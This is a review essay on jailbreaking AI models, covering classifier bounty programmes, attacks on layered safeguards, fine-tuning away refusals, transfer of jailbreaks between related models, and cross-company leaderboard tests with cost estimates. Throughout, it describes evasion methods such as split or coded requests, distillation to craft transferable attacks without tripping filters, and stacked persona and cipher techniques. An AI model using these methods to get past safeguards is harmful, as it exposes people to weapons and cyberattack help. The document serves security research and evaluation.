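Anthropic let anyone try to get a model protected by its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak and another used a nearly universal one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the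 Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the first system. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, which a filter that saw only the answer might not understand. These disguises make the model less accurate, because it has to do extra work to handle them. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive worse advice. The researchers still worry about the large gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that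 reduces accuracy less.

The new system examines the question and the answer together. A detector first reads the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores. On a collection of old jailbreaks, the errors of the detector and the classifier were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers. The Swiss cheese argument depends on this independence, but a static test can't show that the two would have different weaknesses against an adaptive attacker.

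The new system uses 3.5% of the computing power of its predecessor. In a month's trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% in the original paper, but in their own comparison the previous generation flagged 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals may be much smaller than the 0.38% figure suggests.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak. They found one attack that the researchers class as high-risk, meaning that it got more than five of the eight questions answered at half detail. The previous generation had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and if failures occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The lower failure rate could therefore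 be partly luck.

A footnote in the same paper gives another reason for caution. Testers in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Other researchers have attacked layered safeguards. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a research system built from open-weight models. They got past its safeguards on 71% of harmful requests when they could send queries and see which layer blocked them, and on 33% when they prepared the attack without any access to the system. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) defeated Anthropic's classifiers and the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5 with an automated attack that relies only on whether each query is blocked. However, the attack took months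 to develop, needed 660,000 to 800,000 queries costing $210 to $330, and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

An ordinary account that set off the filters so often would probably be banned long before the attack succeeded, unless the attacker could spread the work over many accounts. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that operators look for suspicious patterns across queries as well as judging each one separately. They attacked the version of Anthropic's classifiers running on 27 November 2025, four days before the trial of the newer system began.

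### Attackers who hold the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can run it without the classifiers, leaving only its trained refusals, which may offer little protection. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty programme against Claude with different protections. A version without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%, so most of the reduction came from the classifiers. The figures start low because many participants had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, so the sample probably understates how much safety training helps against blunter requests.

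Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it to comply. FAR.AI, the research organisation where most of the STACK team worked, demonstrated this in 2025, and Microsoft did so in February 2026. The attacker needs hardware that can train the model, which costs more for larger models. But he doesn't have to search for a jailbreak, and no operator can see his queries or ban him. He can also ask his questions in plain words, which avoids the loss of accuracy caused by disguising them.

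Anyone who can do the necessary training can usually remove an open-weight model's safeguards completely. Circuit Breakers builds its protection into the weights, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time by prompting alone.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

Larger classifiers seem to work better. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and set them to the same false-alarm rate. The larger ones caught more jailbreaks. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack absent from their training data. More training data helped too, as did including more varied ways of disguising requests in that data.

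A defender can get some of this benefit without running a second large model. The detector in Anthropic's newer system computes a simple weighted sum of the internal activity of the large model it protects. In tests on old jailbreaks, it did better than a separate small classifier and almost as well as one three times that size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a detector on an open-weight model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion weights.

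These results do not show that larger chatbots are harder to jailbreak. In the AgentDojo tests, the search attack succeeded in every case against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model of its family, but in only 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, the small version of GPT-5. The companies do not publish these models' sizes, and they trained them differently. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained its model better to resist injections. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would close most of the gap.

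### Laboratory attackers and real ones

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken. They explicitly did not study how hard it was. Their search also used the filters' confidence scores, which let an attacker see whether he is getting closer to passing the filter. With a real product, he may see only that his message was blocked.

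Anthropic's public challenge also made things easier for the attackers. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough harmful detail. A real attacker who lacks expertise would have to test the instructions by following them, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against new attacks.

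Other features of these tests hindered the attackers or gave them less reason to persist. The prototype bounty paid for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to look for better ones. A government or a well-funded criminal group could also spend far longer on an attack than a volunteer working in their spare time.

Even a known success rate would not directly measure the harm an attack could cause. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a weapon that takes many steps to make, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If he needs details for ten steps and the chances are independent, he gets them all 0.6% of the time. They call the model illustrative. Real steps differ in difficulty, an expert may need help with only one of them, and a universal jailbreak would unlock them all together.

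The people in these experiments are also an unusual sample. Anthropic chose its 405 testers from 800 applicants, partly for their ethical judgement. Their success rate is a poor guide to how often criminals would attempt an attack, or how many would give up after the first refusal.

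## Whether attacks carry over between related models

Reusing a jailbreak on another model takes almost no effort. How much this helps an attacker depends on how often attacks carry over, and experiments have found very different rates.

### How to measure transfer

The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of the attacks that break A that also break B. Suppose a tester tries the same 200 phrasings on the assistants of two bookshops. Forty of them break the first assistant and ten of those forty also break the second, so the transfer rate is 25%. To judge that figure, the tester needs the second assistant's base rate, the share of all 200 phrasings that break it. If 50 of them do, the base rate is also 25%, and phrasings that broke the first assistant are no more likely than the others to break the second. If only 12 do, the base rate is 6%, and trying phrasings on the first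 assistant helps an attacker find ones that break the second.

A model may also answer some harmful requests without being attacked. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) therefore takes the share of requests a model answers under attack and subtracts the share it answers without the attack. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack only if it breaks both models, but divides by all attempted attacks, including those that failed on the first model. Dividing by all attempts gives lower numbers than the transfer rate defined above, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

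Whether an attack works also depends on chance. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore tried every attack on each model ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help they gave. They call the average score the attack's strength and the highest score its success. An attack that gets one full answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

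Models can be related in several ways. Two companies may run the same weights, or one may fine-tune a model that the other published. A developer may replace its model with a successor, either trained from the old weights or from scratch. Models from different developers usually share no weights, but they have learned from much of the same internet text.

An attack that works on one model should nearly always work on another with identical weights, apart from chance and differences in filters or standing instructions. Operators often round the weights to save memory, but this makes little difference. When Tan and colleagues rounded the weights of eight models to 8 or 4 bits, their attack's success rate changed by at most six percentage points. This is a problem for containment if an operator uses one copy of a model to watch another, because the same attack is likely to work on both.

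### Attacks developed on a public base model

The company that supplies the bookshop's assistant probably fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of good bookselling, which is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. An attacker who knows which model the company started from can download the original and study it on his own computer.

Tan and colleagues simulated this with eight open-weight chat models of roughly 7 to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. They developed attacks on the originals and tried them on the 40 fine-tuned versions, without using those versions' answers to improve the attacks. Both the original and fine-tuned models refused nearly every harmful request when asked plainly, so fine-tuning had not simply destroyed their refusals.

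The attacks included GCG, the automated suffix search from 2023, and the researchers' own Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), which relies on the fact that only some jailbreaks still work after fine-tuning. The attacker fine-tunes a few copies of the base model and records which jailbreaks still work on them. He then trains a simple linear classifier to predict this from the base model's internal activity. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right at least about 75% of the time on a fine-tuned version not used in its training. PGP then searches for suffixes that jailbreak the base model and seem likely to keep working after fine-tuning.

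The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack worked, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions. An attack developed on the base model counts only if it also worked on that model.

| Base model | GCG developed on the fine-tuned model itself | GCG developed on the base | PGP developed on the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 24% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 9% | 63% |
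| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 12% | 76% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 44% | 17% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 30% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 65% | 24% | 67% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70% | 40% | 86% |

GCG breaks the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B 47% of the time. If it breaks the original about as often, then 24% means about half of the working attacks carried over. The same reasoning gives about a third for Llama 2 13B.

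PGP did better from the base than GCG did with full access to the target. This is partly because GCG is a weak attack, so PGP's high success rates aren't enough to show that the fine-tuned models inherited their weaknesses. Tan and colleagues also ran a better test, developing the attack on a base the target wasn't built from, and PGP often still worked on more than 60% of requests. It usually did best with the right base, but attacks developed on Qwen 7B did better on a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek 7B than on one of Qwen 7B. A shared base helps the attacker, but much of PGP's success doesn't depend on it.

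When Tan and colleagues followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers, PGP's success fell by only 5 to 13 percentage points. PGP also worked on 52% to 64% of requests against fine-tuned versions of two 70-billion-weight models. However, the researchers froze the original weights of these models and trained only a small set of additional ones, so they stayed closer to their base models than fully fine-tuned models would.

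Attacks that use pictures survive fine-tuning less well. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. They found that altered pictures that jailbroke a base model rarely worked after the whole model was fine-tuned. They thought the pictures were fitted too closely to the base model's exact weights, so they added new random noise to the weights of the model's vision component at every step of the attack. This meant the picture had to work on many slightly different models. They also added text telling the model to begin its reply with a compliant phrase.

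With these changes, the attack succeeded more than 86.5% of the time on fine-tuned versions of two Qwen2-VL models, including versions fine-tuned for safety. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained the compliant phrase and none of the usual refusal words, even if the rest was harmless. Since the attack's text includes an explicit request for that phrase, the figure probably overstates how much harmful help the models gave. In a separate test with prompts chosen to provoke abusive language, an automatic scorer rated about half of the outputs as toxic.

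### Why unrelated models can share weaknesses

PGP's success from the wrong base suggests that models can have weaknesses in common without sharing weights. Angell and colleagues examined whether the way models represent text internally could explain this. They took 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times, which gave about two million answers to score.

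The researchers measured how alike two models are using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that produced the most similar internal activity in the first model, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. They did the same with the second model and compared the lists. The similarity is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 50 prompts, for example, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

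The researchers checked how well an attack's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on another. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen attack that works on model B was stronger on model A than a randomly chosen attack that fails on B. A value of 50% means that an attack's strength on A doesn't help predict whether it works on B. The predictions were always good when the two models were very similar, but for less similar models they were sometimes good and sometimes poor.

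An attack's success on model A can help predict its success on model B even when the transfer rate is low. If only three attacks in a hundred work on B, results on A can be an excellent guide to which three they are, although most of the attacks that break A fail on B. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six models were that large, and three of them were versions of Llama 70B. Related models tend to be similar, so the correlation can't separate the effect of similarity from that of a shared origin.

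Angell and colleagues therefore made unrelated models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", here one from a different model family. They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 questions, all of them harmless. To keep the student from forgetting how to refuse, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data.

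Researchers tested distillation on three pairs of student and teacher models. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models agreed on about 59 of their 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation than before, and so did new GCG attacks that the researchers developed on the student.

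This experiment is the best evidence that similarity causes transfer. But distillation changes the student's behaviour as well as its internal activity, and it may also change which attacks count as strong on the student, so the experiment does not isolate internal activity as the cause. This hardly matters to an attacker, who can ask a company's model thousands of harmless questions, train a student on the answers, and develop a jailbreak on the student. Unlike the attack by Davies and colleagues, which repeatedly triggered a filter for harmful requests, these steps would not trigger one.

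A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that jailbreaks which give the model a persona carry over far more often than those which put the request in a cipher. This fits the explanation, because all the models learned ordinary language from similar text and so respond to role-play in similar ways, whereas their ability to read a particular cipher may depend on chance differences in training.

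### Where transfer fails

Zou and others reported that GCG suffixes developed on small open-weight models also worked on commercial ones such as GPT-4. Meade and colleagues tested this claim on 13 open-weight models. Developers had trained six of them with preference optimisation, a group of methods that includes RLHF, and the other seven only to imitate example answers.

Meade and colleagues developed suffixes on the same combinations of models as Zou and others, spending up to 24 hours on each. The suffixes carried over to some of the models that had learned by imitation, but had almost no effect on the six models trained with preference optimisation. Two other automated attacks gave similar results. They also repeated part of the 2023 experiment under its original conditions and got numbers close to the original ones. They therefore attribute the disagreement with the earlier results to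 their wider choice of models.

Transfer was poor even within a family. Suffixes developed on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, even though Meta used much the same methods to train the two models separately. But even when Meade and colleagues attacked Llama 2 13B directly, GCG raised the share of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Because so few attacks worked on that model, the experiment is weak evidence of how often attacks transfer from it. It does show that an attacker using GCG with a day of computing would have gained almost nothing.

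These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, whose GCG attacks worked on 30% of requests when they attacked fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B directly. But Tan and colleagues developed a separate suffix for each request, while Meade and colleagues looked for one suffix that worked on 25 requests at once, which is harder. Unlike GCG, PGP is also designed to carry over. GCG's poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that better attacks would fail too.

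Altered pictures carry over between models even less than suffixes do. In 2024, Schaeffer and others tested more than 40 vision-language models and found that pictures which jailbroke one model, or several at once, had little or no effect on any other. Rando and others independently found the same. This was surprising because the altered panda and later pictures like it often fool several image classifiers.

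Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference by asking where the attack enters the model. Suppose a network turns an input x into internal activity φ(x), and then into an output w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network could have the same internal activity in different coordinates, Q⁻¹φ(x), with weights Qᵀw that exactly undo the change. The two networks then give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the second network's output is

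Qᵀw · Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ),

which is exactly the output of the first, so the attack carries over perfectly.

If an attacker adds δ directly to the internal activity, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the second change is equally likely to help or hurt the attack, and its average size is only about √(2/(πH)) of the first, where H is the number of dimensions of the internal activity. For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%.

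Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a vision-language model much like a change to its internal activity. Text reaches the language model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a picture first passes through a component that converts it into the model's internal coordinates. They tested the idea by attacking eight language models with 80 vectors that could take any values, inserted where the tokens would go. These vectors could jailbreak the model they were developed on, but mostly had no effect on other models with the same number of dimensions.

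The researchers also used ordinary text suffixes to attack 16 vision-language models, developing each suffix on two of the models and testing it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models with the same underlying language model. Sharing a vision component made little or no difference. A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, presents the alignment of internal coordinates as the deciding factor.

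This condition is stricter than the similarity that Angell and colleagues measured. Rotating a model's internal activity leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so every prompt keeps the same neighbours and the similarity stays at 1. Image attacks can therefore fail to carry over between two models that are similar enough for text attacks to carry over.

The proof also makes it hard to explain the results of a defence that Tan and colleagues propose. Before fine-tuning an open-weight model, the company secretly reorders its internal units and rescales some of its weights without changing its outputs. On four families of models, this cut PGP's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. But until the fine-tuning begins, every text attack on the public model must work equally well on the altered one. Any protection must therefore come from fine-tuning proceeding differently on the altered model,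 and it isn't obvious why that would weaken the attack so much. The result needs independent confirmation before a company relies on it.

### Successors from the same developer

Developers usually have months to learn about attacks on an old model before they release a new one, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, seems to have made little use of that time. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort.

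Struppek and colleagues do not say whether V4-Pro started from V3.2's weights, so their test can't show whether the old attack still works because of inherited weights or a similar approach to safety training. They also developed two other simple attacks, one in 45 minutes and the other in two and a half hours, and each worked 99.6% of the time. If almost any competent attack breaks V4-Pro, the success of an old one is weak evidence that the two models share a particular flaw. The old attack's success is still strong evidence that DeepSeek did not fix a publicly known problem. Because V4-Pro is an open-weight model, a later fix would not reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

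Other developers do block prompts that become well known. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, also from FAR.AI, expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well for this reason. They think the underlying mechanism carries over, so they used ideas from published jailbreaks to write new ones. The DeepSeek result shows that an attacker sometimes doesn't need to write a new version.

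Timm and colleagues also compared two versions of xAI's Grok, using fixed combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. Ten of the combinations assembled by experts were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains (chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks), Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Random combinations also produced more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall.

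A newer model is not necessarily harder to attack, and a developer can fix one domain without fixing the others. Biology was already fairly well defended before the improvement, since only ten of the 500 expert combinations had been universal there. Good defences can also persist across versions, as the same tests found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or its successor Claude Fable 5, nor in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

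An attack developed against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, also worked on other strong Go programs. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and others trained an opponent to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

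KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. Tseng and others tested the result in 2024. As further defences, they trained KataGo repeatedly against new attackers and trained a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every program, mostly with variations on the same trick. This matches what Timm and colleagues expect of jailbreaks, although a Go program has no filters and its opponent can practise against it without limit.

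### Shared weights, shared data and shared safety training

Attacks transfer most reliably between models that share weights, but for image classifiers, sharing a design and training data can be enough. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, starting each from different random weights. Pixel changes that fooled some of the classifiers worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others.

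The evidence on how training data affects transfer is less direct for language models, because none of these experiments changed only a language model's training data. The distillation test comes closest. Its students learned only from the teacher's answers to harmless questions, and attacks developed on them still became more useful against the teacher. Most developers train on much of the same public text, which probably explains some of the transfer between unrelated models. But GCG attacks failed to carry over between two sizes of Llama 2, so similar data and safety training do not guarantee transfer.

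Safety training seems to affect transfer mainly by changing how often attacks work on the target at all. In the experiments of Meade and colleagues, the way the target had learned to refuse was the best predictor of whether a suffix would work, whichever model the suffix came from. The safeguards around a model seem to affect transfer in the same way. In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, 385 of the 500 expert combinations were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, and 231 were on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These total 116 more than the 500 tested, so at least 116 combinations must have been universal on both models, although the models come from different companies. None were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

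If success on Grok were unrelated to success on Gemini, about 178 combinations would be universal on both. The actual overlap is 116, so it doesn't show that the two models are especially alike. It is more likely that both have weak defences against common techniques. A company can therefore do a good deal to reduce transfer, even if its model learned from the same internet as everyone else's.

Angell and colleagues also recommend filters outside the model, because an attacker can imitate the model's internal representations by distillation no matter how well its developer has trained it to refuse. Like Tan and Meade, they attacked models without such filters. However, attacks can transfer to filtered systems too. McKenzie and colleagues sometimes got past a layered system with attacks they had prepared without access to it.

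## Outside tests of deployed models

AI companies mostly test their own safeguards, each in its own way, and compare each new model with the one before it. FAR.AI criticized this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced a comparison across companies. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They used the companies' paid APIs, so the attacks had to get past any filters there as well as the models' own refusals.

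### 1,500 combinations of known techniques

Most jailbreak techniques no longer work alone, so attackers combine them. A customer who wants the bookshop's assistant to reveal the ending of a mystery might ask it to complete an invented reader's guide, claim to be the author's literary agent, put part of the message into a cipher and then ask for more detail. Timm and colleagues collected 67 such techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the request, 21 add pressure or credibility, 17 disguise the text and 6 are follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

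A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker built 500 more from techniques that tend to work in practice. All 1,500 were static attacks. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in a podcast episode about the leaderboard, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that many of the most effective techniques resemble social engineering of a gullible person more than anything technical.

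The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the leaderboard's five domains. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and helped remove requests that would seem innocent if the user left out the purpose.

Answers can be hard to grade because some neither refuse the request nor help the attacker. Gleave gave the example of a model that responds to a question about building explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. Timm and colleagues therefore had a language model score each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An answer counted only if it passed all three tests.

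To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. A combination that worked on at least 54 of the 72 met the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Spending per universal jailbreak found by random search |
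|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model. The expert's combinations did best in the same domains as the random ones, so experience seems to have helped the expert mainly to exploit the same weaknesses more reliably.

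In the technical report, a combination counted if it was universal in a single domain, and none was universal for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The report therefore doesn't support FAR.AI's claim in its announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. Gleave recalled that the most widely effective jailbreak worked in four domains.

### Why biology is better defended

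Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked it before the model wrote anything. Gemini's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests but no more than 3% in any other domain. Grok's system blocked over 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and less than 10% elsewhere. Google and xAI can evidently filter dangerous requests, but they have concentrated on biology.

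Gleave thinks this is partly because developers started with biology and need about a year to make such safeguards reliable. He also thinks the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer in biology. The names of chemical weapons appear in international treaties, so the sensitive part is how to make them, and much of that knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. But he didn't accept this as an excuse for Grok and Gemini. A jailbreak that got answers to all 36 technical requests in a domain still needed answers to half of the requests that openly state a harmful purpose.

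Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in all five domains, but it also blocks harmless questions. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but at most 20% of requests in the other domains, so Sol's success in those domains must have come mostly from the model's own refusals or from checks made while it was answering.

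### How to estimate the cost to break

The $58 for Grok is the amount the researchers spent on random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks they found, so the whole search cost about $3,700. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of this in an appendix.

Their attacker tries combinations in random order. He tests each on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. He then tests the survivors on up to 103 requests. That is roughly how many he needs to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the stronger one. His expected cost is

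c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the price of one query and s is the share of combinations that pass the short test. V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V/W is how many he has to try on average. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful combinations are all different and is larger if many are variations on one idea.

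Suppose a query costs 10 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the short test, one in twenty passes both, and R is 1. The attacker needs an average of 17.5 queries per combination and tries 20 combinations, which costs $35. If he skipped the short test and ran all 103 requests on every combination, he would pay $206.

The method gives costs of $102 to $206 for the four domains in which Grok 4.5 had universal jailbreaks, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are higher than the headline figures, but almost anyone could still afford them. The two methods give different results for where Grok is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for cyberattacks as the lowest figure for any domain, while the appendix lists cyberattacks as the most expensive of the four and chemistry as the cheapest. The correction for near-duplicates may explain some of this difference, but it is questionable here,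 because similarity among the working combinations doesn't change how soon an attacker drawing at random from this pool finds the first one.

### What zero successes can establish

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a thousand combinations of these 67 techniques would pass FAR.AI's test. If a share p of combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 draws would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. Since there are more than 100 million combinations, 300,000 of them could still work. The calculation does not cover techniques outside the pool.

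FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 comes from the same reasoning. When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, the most successes that the result allows at 95% confidence, and get $14,200. This is a lower limit on the average cost, although they describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend. A lucky attacker could succeed with his first combination. The figure is the same for Grok and Gemini in biology as for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, so it reflects the size of FAR.AI's search more than the strength of any particular model.

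The $14,200 also hardly changes when the attacker uses the short test, although under the formula he should save a great deal by dropping failures after 8 queries instead of 103. If almost nothing passed the short test, the limit for such an attacker would be nearer $1,100. In its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports a gap of "more than a hundredfold" between the models, but this compares $58 from one method with $14,200 from another. According to the appendix, if the attacker never uses the short test and biology is excluded, jailbreaking the two strongest models costs at least 15 to 20 times as much as jailbreaking Grok and at least 2 to 7 times as much as jailbreaking Gemini. The true gap could be much larger, because nobody knows the cost of a jailbreak that the search didn't find. The ranking is not in doubt, because it held under every change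 of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, and the difference between 385 successes and none in 500 is too large to be luck.

FAR.AI staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the automatic grader had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures. A jailbreak had to score 75% to count as universal. If the misses fell at random, a perfect jailbreak would score about 76% on average and barely pass. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the true jailbreaks, it would usually fail. But the grader probably misses vague answers more often than detailed ones, since ten expert combinations did pass the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

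The grader probably did not miss many successful jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The hand-checked answers included 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the staff found no true jailbreaks among them after a second look.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the leaderboard doesn't measure their quality. Gleave cited an experiment at ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics questions cut its accuracy by up to 92%, and newer work from Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models. Jailbroken answers from Grok or Gemini may therefore be nearly as good as the models' ordinary ones.

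### Experts who adapt their attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks models before and after release and reports its findings to the developers. Its testers adapt their attacks to each defence, whereas FAR.AI deliberately excluded adaptive attacks from its leaderboard. In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said his team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. He also led the work on boundary point jailbreaking, the automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers.

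Davies found that the time this takes rose sharply between two unnamed models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. He called hours a rough measure. They depend on who is attacking, and his team had presumably become more skilled in the meantime, so the defence may have improved by more than this ratio. But two models chosen for a talk aren't enough to establish a trend.

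The extra time is also needed only where the developer has worked on safeguards. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with the narrow class of biological requests that its safeguards covered, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. These findings fit FAR.AI's results, although the two groups used different methods.

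More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak in a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked models in a variety of situations. Davies plotted each model's resistance against its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. R² was only 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Some researchers had hoped that more intelligent models would be harder to jailbreak because they would recognise what the attacker was doing. Given the weak correlation, Davies credits improvements in resistance to deliberate work by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

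F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, found a similar pattern in July. The latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on its capability tests, but their scores on its security index ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

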